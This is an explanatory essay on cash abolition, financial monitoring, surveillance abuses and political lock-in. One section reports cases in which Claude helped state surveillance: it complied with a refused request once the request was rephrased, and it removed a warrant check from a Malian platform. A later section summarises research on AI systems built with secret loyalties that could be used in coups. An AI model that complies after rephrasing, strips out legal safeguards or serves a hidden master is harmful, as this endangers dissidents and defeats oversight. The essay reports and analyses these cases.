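Bank reports cover only money that passes through a bank, and cash often doesn't. Some economists therefore want to reduce the supply of cash so that more payments leave a record. The best known is Kenneth Rogoff of Harvard University, who argued for this in his 2016 book *The Curse of Cash*.

Rogoff (2016) reports in *The case against cash*, a newspaper summary of the book, that there was about $4,200 of American cash in circulation for every person in the country, almost 80 per cent of it in $100 notes. That is about 34 such notes each, yet 95 per cent of people surveyed say they never hold one. Perhaps half are abroad. Rogoff thinks the underground economy holds many of the rest, because large notes are anonymous, accepted almost everywhere and easy to carry. A million dollars weighs about 10 kg in hundreds and 100 kg in tens.

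Rogoff would phase out large notes over a decade or two, keep notes of $10 and below indefinitely, and give poor households free debit accounts. He expects crime to continue, but with criminals using worse substitutes for cash, such as uncut diamonds, which are expensive to trade, or cryptocurrencies, which governments can stop banks and shops from accepting.

Rogoff (2017), in *Response to Jeffrey Rogers Hummel's Review of The Curse of Cash*, writes that eliminating cash entirely would be a mistake, especially because of privacy, and that he wants a "less-cash" society rather than a cashless one. His plan would keep small notes, so someone who needs $5,000 worth of laboratory equipment could still buy it with 500 ten-dollar notes. Losing large notes would inconvenience a drug cartel but hardly a small group planning one attack. A government that wanted to see the small group's purchases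 would have to abolish small notes too.

### Privacy, cost and power cuts

In an article for the Cato Institute, the economist Jeffrey Rogers Hummel objects that Rogoff's plan might not pay for itself in the United States. By Rogoff's own estimates, governments would collect about $70 billion a year in extra taxes. They could lose up to $98 billion in profits from issuing notes, and the free accounts would cost $32 billion, for a net loss of up to $60 billion. Rogoff replies that governments would lose the full $98 billion only if all cash disappeared, whereas people would replace many of their large notes with small ones. The total also excludes any benefit from less crime, which he thinks is significant but can't quantify. He accepts that the case is weaker for the United States than for most rich countries, where tax evasion is more common.

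Hummel also reports that Rogoff concedes in his book that eliminating cash would have at best a trivial effect on terrorism. Of the crimes in the book, terrorism is the closest to the attacks comprehensive monitoring is meant to prevent.

Rogoff's plan would need further controls to stop people from switching to alternatives. Hummel lists several that the book considers, including strict regulation of cryptocurrencies, measures against anonymous prepaid cards, and a ban or tax on storing large amounts of cash. All of these would also affect people who have done nothing wrong. Hummel also argues that evasion can be a useful check on bad laws. He doubts that the United States would have repealed alcohol prohibition if countless Americans had been unable to ignore it.

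Privacy is the simplest reason to keep cash. A complete record of someone's payments can reveal their religion, illnesses, politics and love affairs. Whoever runs the payment system can also block payments, and governments have frozen protesters' accounts.

Cash also works when electronic payments don't. *Keep calm and carry cash* (Faella and Zamora-Pérez, 2025), an article for the European Central Bank, examines demand for cash in four crises and argues that its ability to work offline becomes especially important under stress. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, the crises were the Covid-19 pandemic, Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the Greek debt crisis and the April 2025 power cut in Spain and Portugal. The newspaper adds that authorities in the Netherlands, Finland and Austria now advise households to keep enough cash for several days of essential purchases. A society without cash would be more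 vulnerable to a cyberattack on the power grid or the banks, which is one of the attacks that monitoring is meant to prevent.

### India withdraws 86 per cent of its currency

India provided the largest test of what happens when a government suddenly makes people bring their cash to a bank. At 8:15 pm on 8 November 2016, Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced that the 500- and 1,000-rupee notes, then worth about $7.50 and $15, would stop being legal tender at midnight. People could deposit the old notes until the end of the year but could spend them only on a few things, such as utility bills and train tickets. The stated aims were to fight "black money" (income hidden from the tax authorities), corruption and counterfeiting.

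The two notes made up 86 per cent of the currency by value. To keep the plan secret, the government had printed few replacements, so the cash people could use fell by 75 per cent overnight. For a while, nobody could withdraw more than 20,000 rupees (about $300) a week from a bank account.

*Cash and the Economy*, by Chodorow-Reich, Gopinath and colleagues, estimated the damage. The researchers used central bank records of where the new notes went to compare districts that got replacements much faster than others. The differences in speed were essentially random with respect to local economic conditions. The researchers measured economic activity with a household survey of employment and satellite images of lights at night, because national statistics largely miss the informal economy, which relies on cash.

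The share of currency replaced differed by about 50 percentage points between districts at the 90th and 10th percentiles, but output differed by only about 4. People got around the shortage through means such as cards, electronic wallets, informal credit and shops that still accepted old notes. Adding up the districts, Chodorow-Reich and colleagues estimate that the shortage cut economic activity by at least 3 per cent in November and December, or at least 2 per cent over the whole quarter. The effect faded over the next few months.

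The government had hoped that people with black money would not dare to deposit it, since they would have to explain where it came from, and that their notes would then become worthless. But 99.3 per cent of the notes, by value, were returned. The Reserve Bank of India's *Currency Management*, a chapter of its annual report for 2017–18, puts the value of the returned notes at 15,310.73 billion rupees. Scroll.in's *Over 99% of banned notes in circulation before demonetisation have been returned* cites the same annual report for the value in circulation on the day of the announcement, 15,417.93 billion rupees. The missing 107 billion rupees were worth about $1.6 billion, and some of those notes were probably just lost.

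### What the 99.3 per cent means

The return rate shows that the policy destroyed very little hidden wealth. If 5 per cent of the withdrawn notes were illicit hoards, and all the missing notes came from them, the hoarders would have lost 14 per cent of their notes (0.7 ÷ 5) and got the other 86 per cent into banks. If the hoards were larger, the hoarders lost an even smaller share.

It doesn't show that there was little hidden wealth to begin with. Much of that wealth may have been in property, gold or foreign accounts, which the policy didn't touch. Someone with 10 million rupees in hidden cash could also ask 50 relatives and employees to deposit 200,000 each, just as people split up deposits to stay below the American reporting limit.

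A high return rate also doesn't prove that the policy exposed nobody. A deposit leaves a named record that tax inspectors can ask the depositor about years later, so even a return rate of 100 per cent could be a success. The return rate doesn't measure whether it was, because that depends on how many tax payments and convictions resulted from the deposit records, minus those that would have happened anyway.

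Withdrawing the old notes exposed few counterfeits. The banking system detected about 805,000 fake 500- and 1,000-rupee notes of the old design over the two financial years in which banks took in and checked the old notes. That is roughly one fake for every 27,000 of the approximately 22 billion such notes in circulation in March 2016. The figures leave out police seizures, and people who knew their notes were fake had good reason not to hand them in. Counterfeiters soon began copying the new notes. Banks found 837 fakes of the new 500- and 2,000-rupee notes in the first financial year and 27,821 in the second.

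The fall in cash use didn't last either. By the end of March 2018, currency in circulation was 101.8 per cent of its level before the announcement, according to The Wire's *How Successful Was Demonetisation*. This was about 88 per cent of what it would have been on the earlier trend, so demonetisation may have had some lasting effect. But more than a third of the banknotes by value were now 2,000-rupee notes, which make money easier to hide because each is worth twice as much as the largest old note.

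India is a poor test of Rogoff's plan because he recommends it only for rich countries and it would take at least ten years. He wrote in his book, which went to press before Modi's announcement, that it was far too soon for most emerging markets to think of phasing out their currencies.

### Nigeria and Sweden

Nigeria had much the same experience as India. In October 2022 its central bank announced that it would replace the 200-, 500- and 1,000-naira notes, and gave people until the end of January 2023 to hand in the old ones. It said that people were hoarding most of the currency outside the banks, and hoped to make counterfeiting and ransom payments to kidnappers harder. But it issued far too few new notes. People queued for hours at cash machines, electronic transfers often failed under the extra load, and crowds attacked several banks. In March the Supreme Court ruled that the old notes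 were valid until the end of the year, which largely undid the policy.

Nigerians already had an official electronic alternative, the eNaira, a digital version of the currency that the central bank launched in October 2021. The International Monetary Fund found that in an average week of the eNaira's first year, 98.5 per cent of wallets were not used. Offering people a traceable substitute for cash is evidently not enough to make them adopt it, and taking away their cash before they do causes hardship.

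Sweden became nearly cashless without any such order. Many bank branches stopped handling cash, shops could refuse it, and most adults started using Swish, a payment app that the large banks launched in 2012. Sweden is the closest thing to a test of what a rich country looks like when nearly every ordinary payment leaves a record.

Bank robberies in Sweden, once dozens a year, almost disappeared. Fraud rose sharply, and much of it involved tricking people into approving payments with their electronic identification. Organised crime survived, and fatal shootings, most of them connected with criminal gangs, reached a record in 2022. Many other things changed over the same years, so these trends can't show what the decline of cash caused. But they show that a country can record nearly all its retail payments and still have a serious problem with organised crime.

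Swedish authorities have since started to protect cash. A law in force since 2021 requires the largest banks to provide places to withdraw and deposit it. The government advises households to keep some at home in case of a crisis or war, and the central bank wants people to be able to buy essentials such as food and medicine with cash.

### Less to steal

The evidence that reducing cash reduces crime is stronger for street crime. In the 1990s, American states switched welfare benefits from paper cheques to debit cards. Many recipients had no bank account and used to cash the whole cheque at once, which made them attractive targets for robbers and burglars. *Less Cash, Less Crime* (Wright, Tekin and colleagues, 2017) estimates that the switch cut the overall crime rate by 9.2 per cent in Missouri and counties in neighbouring states.

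Wright and colleagues explain the method in a 2014 version that covers only Missouri. The state introduced the cards in eight groups of counties between June 1997 and May 1998, and nobody had chosen the order with crime in mind. The researchers compared the change in crime in counties that had switched with the change over the same months in those that had not. If crime fell by 12 per cent in counties with cards and 2 per cent in those without, they would attribute 10 percentage points to the cards. They also allowed for each county's long-term trend.

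| Missouri, 2014 version | Estimated change | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| All crime | −9.8% | Yes |
| Assault | −12.5% | Yes |
| Theft without force or break-in | −9.6% | Yes |
| Burglary | −7.9% | Weakly |
| Robbery | +2.8% | No |
| Car theft | +2.8% | No |
| Drug arrests | −1.2% | No |

The robbery result is puzzling because robbery should depend on cash more than any other crime. Wright and colleagues point out that most Missouri counties have few robberies or none, so the data provide little evidence about them. When they treated only St Louis and the county containing Kansas City as having switched, the estimates for robbery became negative, but the estimate from their most careful model was still too uncertain to rule out chance.

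Other checks were also less than reassuring. Leaving out counties that bordered one with a different payment system, where criminals could have crossed the border, reduced the estimated fall in all crime to 4.6 per cent, which could be due to chance. Rape, which the cards should not affect, showed no statistically significant change, but the estimate was a fall of 17 per cent, so the test was too imprecise to rule out some other cause that reduced crime in general. After May 1998 every county had the cards, so the comparison covers less than a year.

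Hunt's doctoral dissertation, *How Large Changes in the Functioning Economy Effect Crime Rates in America* (2017), repeated the analysis for the whole country and found only "modest support". The effect is probably real, but it may be smaller than 9 or 10 per cent.

A more precise experiment took place in Montevideo, Uruguay, which banned cash payments at petrol stations at night. Gandelman, Munyo and Schertz (2023), in *Does Paying with Cards Reduce Crime at Stores*, used the exact locations of crimes and found that robberies near the stations fell by 25 per cent or more. They found no such fall during the day, when customers could still pay cash, or in crimes such as domestic violence, and no sign that the robbers had moved elsewhere.

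Crime fell in Missouri and Montevideo because criminals had less cash to steal, and police didn't need to examine payment records for this to happen. Neither study is about exposing hidden activity. Someone building a bomb or growing a pathogen isn't trying to steal cash, so these results give no reason to expect that traceable payments would stop them.

### Digital money with adjustable privacy

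A central bank digital currency is electronic money that people can hold as a direct claim on the central bank, like a banknote. In principle, its designers can choose how much information to record about each payment and who may see it.

China's digital yuan is the largest test of this idea. The People's Bank of China describes its approach as "controllable anonymity", in which small payments are anonymous and large ones are traceable. People can open the most basic wallet with only a phone number, but it has low payment and balance limits. To raise the limits, they must provide an identity document and a bank account.

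The small payments are anonymous mainly to shops and other users. Chinese phone numbers are registered under people's real names, so the state can connect a phone-only wallet to its owner if the phone company hands over the name. The central bank says phone companies may do this only where the law allows it. Privacy therefore depends on the law and on officials following it, which users cannot check. Since January 2026, banks have also paid interest on wallets with a verified identity but not on phone-only wallets, which gives people a reason to give up their remaining anonymity.

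The European Central Bank has promised more privacy for its planned digital euro, including an offline version in which only the payer and the recipient would know the details of a payment. In October 2025 it said it could issue the first digital euros in 2029 if EU lawmakers passed the necessary regulation in 2026. In the United States, by contrast, President Trump prohibited federal agencies in January 2025 from creating or promoting a central bank digital currency, partly on grounds of privacy, and in July the House of Representatives passed a bill to write a ban into law.

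An offline digital euro with cash-like privacy would leave the same gap in monitoring as cash, though a balance limit could keep the gap small. The designers could not close the gap without removing that privacy.

### What a payment record would show

Reducing cash works best against people who can't easily switch to something else. A robber at a petrol station at night has few alternatives, but someone hiding wealth can use gold, property, foreign currency, cryptocurrency or other people's bank accounts. A government that wants to trace hidden money has to follow it into each of these, and the extra controls listed in Rogoff's book show how extensive that tracing could become.

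When cash is reduced, people who depend on it lose access to ordinary services. Wright and colleagues warn that without cash, unlicensed car mechanics, informal childminders and undocumented immigrants could be shut out of the economy, along with the poor customers who rely on them. The welfare cards may have had a similar effect. Using the date on which each US county switched to the cards, Oh finds that they reduced the number of shops authorised to accept food benefits by 9.6 per cent.

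Few purchases of AI services are made in cash. Cloud companies and AI developers sell online and take cards and bank transfers, so nearly all their customers already leave a payment record. But that record contains little information. If someone rents eight advanced chips for 30 days at $3 per chip per hour, the bank sees a payment of $17,280 to a cloud company, with a name and a date. The same record could come from a start-up building a customer-service chatbot, a university laboratory studying proteins, or a group running a stolen model to plan an attack. A payment for a $20 chatbot subscription is even less informative, since millions of people have one.

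Like bank reports, payment records are more useful once there is a suspect, because an investigator could then see that the person who rented the chips also bought a DNA synthesis machine. Abolishing cash would add some missing purchases to those records, such as second-hand chips or laboratory equipment bought from a stranger. But the records can also point to the wrong person. The activist who broke into European political organisations used stolen API keys, so any bills for the AI model went to the keys' owners. And someone who runs an open-weight model on a computer they already own makes no new payment.

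## How have monitoring powers been abused?

Monitoring can do four kinds of damage, and a safeguard against one may not prevent another. Officials may deliberately use it against political opponents. A payment record, for instance, reveals little about a planned attack but can clearly show that somebody gave money to a protest. Officials may also start using monitoring for purposes that nobody approved, which is known as mission creep. People who have done nothing wrong may stop reading, speaking or organising because they think someone is watching. Finally, outsiders may steal the records.

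### Canada freezes protesters' accounts

In early 2022, truckers and others protesting against vaccine mandates blocked central Ottawa for weeks. On 14 February Prime Minister Justin Trudeau invoked the Emergencies Act, which no government had used since Parliament passed it in 1988. Regulations under the act required banks to find customers taking part in the banned protests, freeze their accounts without a court order, and report them to the police or the intelligence service. The banks froze about 280 accounts holding about 8 million Canadian dollars. The government ended the emergency nine days after it began.

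Parliament had put several safeguards in the act because civil liberties were suspended during the October Crisis of 1970, as *Federal Court of Appeal Sides with CCF* points out. The Canadian Constitution Foundation, which published it, was one of the groups that sued. The government needed reasonable grounds to believe that national security was under threat and that no other law could deal with the threat. Parliament had to vote on the emergency, and a public inquiry had to follow. The House of Commons voted in favour, and the judge who led the inquiry concluded, with some reluctance, that the government had met the legal test.

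The Federal Court ruled in January 2024 that the government's 2022 invocation of the Emergencies Act was unreasonable, and the Federal Court of Appeal unanimously upheld that ruling on 16 January 2026. The appeal court found no threat to the security of Canada as the law defines it, and no national emergency that the provinces and other laws could not handle, according to Mondaq's *Freedom Convoy Federal Court of Appeal Upholds Finding of No Emergency*. Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency* notes that police cleared similar protests elsewhere in Canada with their ordinary powers. The court also held that freezing accounts and sharing customers' information breached the constitutional protection against unreasonable search and seizure, as JURIST's *Canada appeals court finds 2022 Emergencies Act invocation unreasonable* (2026) reports.

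The government has asked the Supreme Court for permission to appeal. The Attorney General of Canada's *Memorandum of Argument* (2026) argues that the courts need clearer principles for reviewing a response to an "urgent and fast-moving crisis".

This is a borderline case of political use. The courts found that the government broke the law, but not that it wanted to punish an opinion, and the blockade was a serious problem for people who lived there. But the safeguards were slow. Banks froze the accounts within days, while the first ruling took 23 months and the appeal ruling 47. The rulings may deter a future government, but they came too late to help anyone who couldn't pay the rent in February 2022 because their account was frozen.

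### Governments that used Claude to watch dissidents

There is less doubt about the motive in the surveillance cases in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report. Between January and July 2026, the company found state agencies, their contractors and commercial spyware firms using Claude to build or run surveillance systems. These are some of the cases:

| Who used Claude | What for | What the safeguards did |
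|---|---|---|
| A consultant to Mali's intelligence service | Designing a platform to monitor about 25 million SIM cards, roughly one per inhabitant | The ban stopped the consultant's work on Claude, but the agency kept the platform |
| Chinese police and state security offices | Daily reports on dissidents, and a list of ten private citizens to intercept, summon or watch | Claude refused one request but complied when the user rephrased it |
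| A Chinese religious affairs intelligence unit | Files on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists, Falun Gong and Taiwanese Christians, with notes on possible leverage | Anthropic banned the accounts |
| A probable contractor for Chinese state security | Profiling Uyghurs in Syria and trying to recruit informants | Claude refused to help with covert interrogation or create fake personas on a large scale |
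| Two Iranian security units | A browser extension that collected people's identities, and a search of 155,216 tweets that picked out 39 opposition accounts | Claude refused openly stated profiling requests but often helped with the software |

Malian law requires a court order before anyone discloses certain surveillance records. The consultant's platform had a component that could write an intelligence dossier on any phone number, and that component included a warrant check. Because the check was a piece of software, one person could remove it, and the consultant had Claude do so at the operator's request.

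In Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says AI is making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient rather than changing whom governments target. That is still a large change, because the cost of labour used to limit how many people a government could watch closely, and that limit protected people even where the law didn't. The Chinese religious affairs unit used to need many teams of analysts and now produces thousands of investigations a month from a single office.

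Three researchers at Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital surveillance, analysed the report in Just Security. *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression* (Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen, 2026) calls on AI companies to help curb this misuse. According to a summary by the anoni.net community, *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026), one of its main recommendations is that companies warn the communities under surveillance, who usually aren't their customers and wouldn't otherwise find out. Another is that detection systems look for telling combinations, such as tracking someone's location while listing their weaknesses and guessing their politics, instead of obvious keywords.

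The report covers only what one company could detect in a short period, and it doesn't show that any of this reconnaissance led to a physical attack. Anthropic discovered all this by monitoring its own users, which is awkward for critics of monitoring.

### From foreign spies to campaign donors

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is probably the best-documented case of mission creep, because a special court reviews how agencies use it and the government publishes some of the court's opinions. Since 2008, the law has let the National Security Agency (NSA) collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each target. If a target writes to an American, the American's messages go into the NSA's database too, and the FBI can search part of it by the American's name.

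As a safeguard, each FBI search had to be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime, and the Justice Department audited searches afterwards. A court opinion that the government released in May 2023 recorded more than 278,000 improper FBI searches. Agents had looked up people arrested in the protests after the police killing of George Floyd, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The analyst who searched for the donors suspected foreign influence on the campaign, but the Justice Department found that only eight of the search terms had enough of a foreign connection to justify the search.

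Many of these searches were probably careless rather than malicious. FBI software used to include the Section 702 data in a search unless the agent chose to leave it out. In 2021 the bureau reversed that default and began requiring a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. By the official count, searches for Americans fell from as many as 3.4 million in 2021 to 57,094 in 2023. More than half of the 2021 total came from one hacking investigation, but even excluding those searches, the number fell by about 96 per cent.

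Reformers want legal limits as well as better software. Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reports in *Keep Pushing* (2026) that lawmakers were insisting that the FBI get a probable-cause warrant before reading Americans' information. The House of Representatives had rejected a warrant requirement in 2024 on a tied vote of 212 to 212. Officials have long argued that the programme is vital for preventing terrorist attacks and catching spies, and that waiting for a warrant could take too long.

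Congress let the law expire in June 2026. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Democratic support had collapsed after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist mortgage official, as temporary head of the intelligence agencies. The collection has continued, however, because existing court orders allow it until 17 March 2027. In November, supporters hoped to renew the law through the annual defence bill (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*).

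### Everyone who used a card in Washington

Bank monitoring began as a way to find criminal money. After a crowd stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Bank of America gave the FBI a list of everyone who had used one of its cards in the Washington area around that date. The bank did so voluntarily, without a warrant or subpoena, according to *Financial Surveillance in the United States* (2024), an interim report by the House Judiciary Committee's Republican majority staff. The committee's Democratic minority did not join the report.

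With narrow exceptions, federal law requires investigators to use some form of legal process to get a customer's bank records. The committee's staff say the FBI can get around this by telling banks which people or patterns it considers suspicious. A bank then files a suspicious activity report, which the FBI can read without a warrant. The staff allege that in the weeks after the riot, the FBI and FinCEN encouraged banks to file reports on hundreds of Americans "without any clear criminal nexus". At least one bank asked for legal process first.

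The Treasury told the committee that filing is the bank's responsibility and that strong confidentiality rules protect the reports. FinCEN's deputy director said that Congress had designed the system to encourage voluntary filing. Bank of America has said it follows the law. An FBI official testified that he had the bank's list withdrawn from the bureau's systems because it contained no allegations of a federal crime.

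The report's language is partisan (its subtitle says the government "weaponized" the Bank Secrecy Act), but it quotes internal emails that readers can judge for themselves. Some of the emails date from mid-January 2021, when Trump was still president, so it is hard to see the episode simply as one party spying on the other. The FBI had a real crime to investigate, but the list was too broad and would have included people who had only bought lunch.

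Few controls limit who looks at bank reports. At least 25,000 officials could search them through FinCEN's system, and they ran 3,362,735 searches in 2023. That is far too many for anyone to review one by one, though it doesn't show that any of the searches were improper.

### What people stop doing

Surveillance can do harm even if no official ever acts on it. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 190,000 informers in 1989, a little over 1 per cent of the population. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2021), the economists Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch estimated the long-term effects of living among these informers.

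The Stasi may have recruited more heavily in places that were already restless or poor, so simply comparing counties with many informers to counties with few would be misleading. Lichter and his colleagues instead compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border. Such neighbours could be alike in most ways but have quite different numbers of informers, because the Stasi's district offices had some freedom to decide how many to recruit. The researchers also predicted each county's informer density from the rest of its district, so that the county's own peculiarities would not drive the result.

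"The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance", a study of Stasi spying in East Germany, found that people from the more heavily watched counties had less trust in strangers and institutions after reunification. They also had lower incomes, were more exposed to unemployment and were less likely to work for themselves.

The study's design is good, but it doesn't rule out other explanations. A district with a zealous Stasi chief may also have had zealous party officials, who could have done damage themselves. Some of the distrust may also have begun after 1990, when people could read their files and find out which of their friends had informed on them. And the study compares more surveillance with less inside a dictatorship that imprisoned its critics. It is reasonable evidence about what a network of informers does to a society, but weak evidence about, for example, the effects of a register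 of AI chips.

Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, studied a much milder kind of surveillance in *Chilling Effects* (2016). In June 2013 Edward Snowden began to reveal how much internet traffic the National Security Agency was collecting. Penney counted monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics from January 2012 to August 2014. He chose the articles using keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. Views had been rising before the disclosures, then dropped suddenly by about 20 to 30 per cent, depending on the measure, and kept falling. Other groups of articles showed no comparable drop.

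The Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013 could also explain the fall in views of terrorism articles. It would have sent many people to those articles, and their interest would have faded at about the time of Snowden's disclosures. The comparison articles don't rule this out, because the bombing gave people no reason to read them. Penney's view counts also seem to have left out phones just as readers were moving to them, though that should have affected the comparison articles too. A separate study of Google searches, by Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker, found smaller falls in searches for sensitive terms. Some chilling effect therefore seems likely, but its size is uncertain.

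Interviews show more directly how surveillance harms people, though not how common the harm is. Carine Kanimba, whose father was an imprisoned Rwandan dissident, learned that Pegasus spyware had probably been active on her phone while she was discussing his release with European officials. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Silenced by Surveillance*, she describes her horror that the operators could know "my private thoughts and actions, at any moment they desired". Citizen Lab found in earlier interviews with exiles that such threats lead people to censor themselves and give up their advocacy.

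### Stolen records

A government that never misuses its records can still have them stolen. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management discovered that hackers, whom American officials linked to China, had taken the background-check records of 21.5 million people. The records covered applicants' debts, drug use, foreign contacts and relatives. The hackers also took 5.6 million people's fingerprints.

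The agency had security rules and an inspector general who checked whether it followed them. In November 2014 he reported that 11 of its 47 major systems were running without a valid security authorisation. The hackers got in with a contractor's stolen login, and the agency had been slow to require a second form of identification. The inspector general's checks found the weakness, but the agency didn't fix it in time. Background checks are a targeted measure, so theft is a danger for narrow monitoring too.

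Monitoring systems also contain the names of people under investigation, which spies particularly want. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese hackers had broken into American telephone companies and may have reached the systems that carry out court-ordered wiretaps.

AI now lets amateurs commit this kind of theft. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that two people, whom Anthropic described as undergraduates in Hunan, ran swarms of AI agents against roughly fifty organisations and took citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency. If such people broke into an AI company's user records, users could change their passwords, but not their fingerprints or past conversations.

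### May a supplier refuse?

The US government and Anthropic are also in dispute over whether an AI company may limit how the government uses its models. Anthropic's terms for national security customers prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans" and "lethal autonomous warfare". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of Defense (now the Department of War), ordered the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept, but the company refused. On 3 March he formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a "significant supply chain risk". The department then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes this account from the court's opinion.

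On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for the department's view of the risk. A federal court in California had earlier ruled for Anthropic on a parallel designation.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling conflicts with the California decision and gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

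The department has a reasonable argument that Congress and the courts, rather than an unelected company, should decide what the government may do. But "any lawful use" is a weak limit because the law allows a great deal. In Ball's example of agencies unmasking protesters, the agencies buy the bulk data legally, and AI makes the matching easy.

But a company's refusal is a weak safeguard too. Tech Policy Press's *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans* points out that Anthropic objected only to surveillance inside the United States, so its objection didn't cover most of the world. The department also turned to OpenAI instead, which within days was trying to clarify that its own contract would limit surveillance of Americans.

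### Does abuse condemn every system?

Defenders of monitoring reply that these cases show the need for better oversight. They argue that bribe-taking by some officers is no reason to abolish the police. In their view, a chip registry with outside auditors and heavy penalties for misuse would be very different from a Malian surveillance platform that officials can use without a warrant.

They can also argue that a long list of known abuses may be a sign that oversight works. The public knows about the FBI's improper searches because auditors looked for them and a court documented them. Mali's platform became public only because an American company investigated one of its own customers. Judging governments by their number of known abuses would therefore favor the most secretive ones.

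An absence of scandals is no evidence that a monitoring system is safe. Its defenders would need to measure the rate of abuse by having independent auditors check a random sample of searches and publish the share that broke the rules. They would then need to show that the rate falls when a safeguard is added, and that the system still catches what it is meant to catch.

Section 702 comes closest to providing this. Searches for Americans fell steeply after the 2021 changes, and the FBI later reported that more than 98 per cent of its searches met the standard. With 57,094 searches, an error rate of 2 per cent would mean about 1,100 improper ones a year, far fewer than the earlier 278,000. But the figures aren't fully reliable. In 2025 the Justice Department's inspector general described a filtering tool that agents had been using for searches the FBI hadn't counted.

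The speed of correction also matters, because a court that rules two years after an account was wrongly frozen can do little for the owner. An auditor who finds the mistake within a week can get the account unfrozen. Defenders of monitoring would have a stronger case if they could point to systems that usually corrected their mistakes within days.

The FBI's improvement also happened while its leaders were trying to keep Congress's support for Section 702, which gave them a strong reason to cooperate. The improvement is much weaker evidence of how well the same safeguards would work under leaders who wanted to get rid of them.

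## Could a monitoring system become permanent?

The FBI cut its improper searches when Congress could still refuse to renew the law behind them. A monitoring system is far more dangerous if nobody outside it has similar power over the people who run it. The extreme case is **lock-in**, in which a political arrangement becomes so entrenched that later generations can't change it.

Ordinary inertia is a milder problem than lock-in. The $10,000 threshold for reporting cash transactions has lasted more than half a century, but Congress could raise it at any time. Under lock-in, no legislature, court, army or popular movement would still have the power to change anything.

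### Why totalitarian states have fallen

The economist Bryan Caplan (2008), in *The totalitarian threat*, asks how a totalitarian government, one that tries to control every part of its subjects' lives, could last. The main totalitarian governments so far have not lasted long. When he previewed the chapter on the website Econlib (2005), he pointed out that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao died.

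The overview *Stable totalitarianism* estimates that totalitarian regimes have killed over 100 million people, and lists war, resistance and failed successions as the usual causes of their fall. Caplan adds that seeing freer countries do better demoralised these regimes.

East Germany is a good test of whether surveillance can keep a government in power, because few states have watched their people more closely. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. Thousands of armed police and soldiers were waiting, but they held their fire. The Soviet Union had made clear that it would not send troops. Hungary had opened its border with Austria, and most East Germans could see on West German television how people lived on the other side. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. The Stasi had plenty of information about the opposition, but the government no longer had forces willing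 to suppress it.

North Korea is the main counterexample. The Kim family has ruled since 1948, has passed power from father to son twice, and punishes people for watching foreign television. So a totalitarian state can survive for much longer than a few decades if it manages succession and keeps its citizens from comparing their lives with those of people abroad. North Korea still depends on its soldiers' obedience and on trade with China.

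### What AI could change

Surveillance is most useful to a ruler while the opposition is still small. Suppose a plot to remove a dictator needs 200 people, and each new recruit brings a 1 per cent chance that the secret police find out. The plot has about a 13 per cent chance of reaching full strength undetected (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.134). If AI reads everyone's messages and the chance rises to 5 per cent per recruit, the plot stays hidden about once in 29,000 attempts. The same calculation applies to organising a strike or a new political party, whose potential members may never learn how many others agree with them.

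Better detection would not have saved East Germany's government on its own, since 70,000 people were already in the street. For that it needed obedient forces. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that rulers have always needed the cooperation of many people, any of whom might refuse, and that AI could remove this check. They describe three dangers:

- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to them personally.
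- Somebody could build a secret loyalty into AI systems that many institutions then adopt, and which behave normally until that person needs them.
- A few people, perhaps at one company or in one government project, could have sole access to the most capable systems.

A monitoring system run by AI would be an obvious place for a secret loyalty. Whoever controlled it could tell it to overlook one conspiracy and report all the others.

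Human institutions also drift because their founders die and their successors want other things. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that institutions built on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially any mental work people can do, could instead pursue a fixed set of goals for millions of years. An AI system doesn't age, and its operators can store exact copies of it and compare them.

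If each copy has a 1 per cent chance of becoming corrupted between two checks, and the majority overrules the rest at each check, then with three copies the majority will be corrupted about 0.03 per cent of the time. With seven, this happens about once in three million checks. This only works if the copies fail independently. A flaw in the original is in every copy, so majority voting will preserve it.

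That leaves outside competitors, which a world government would not have. Bostrom concedes that if a pernicious ideology or interest group ever captured such a government, it could be "game over for political progress", because the rulers might never allow an experiment that revealed a better way to live. East Germans could watch West German television and escape through Hungary, but people under a world government would have no other country to watch or flee to.

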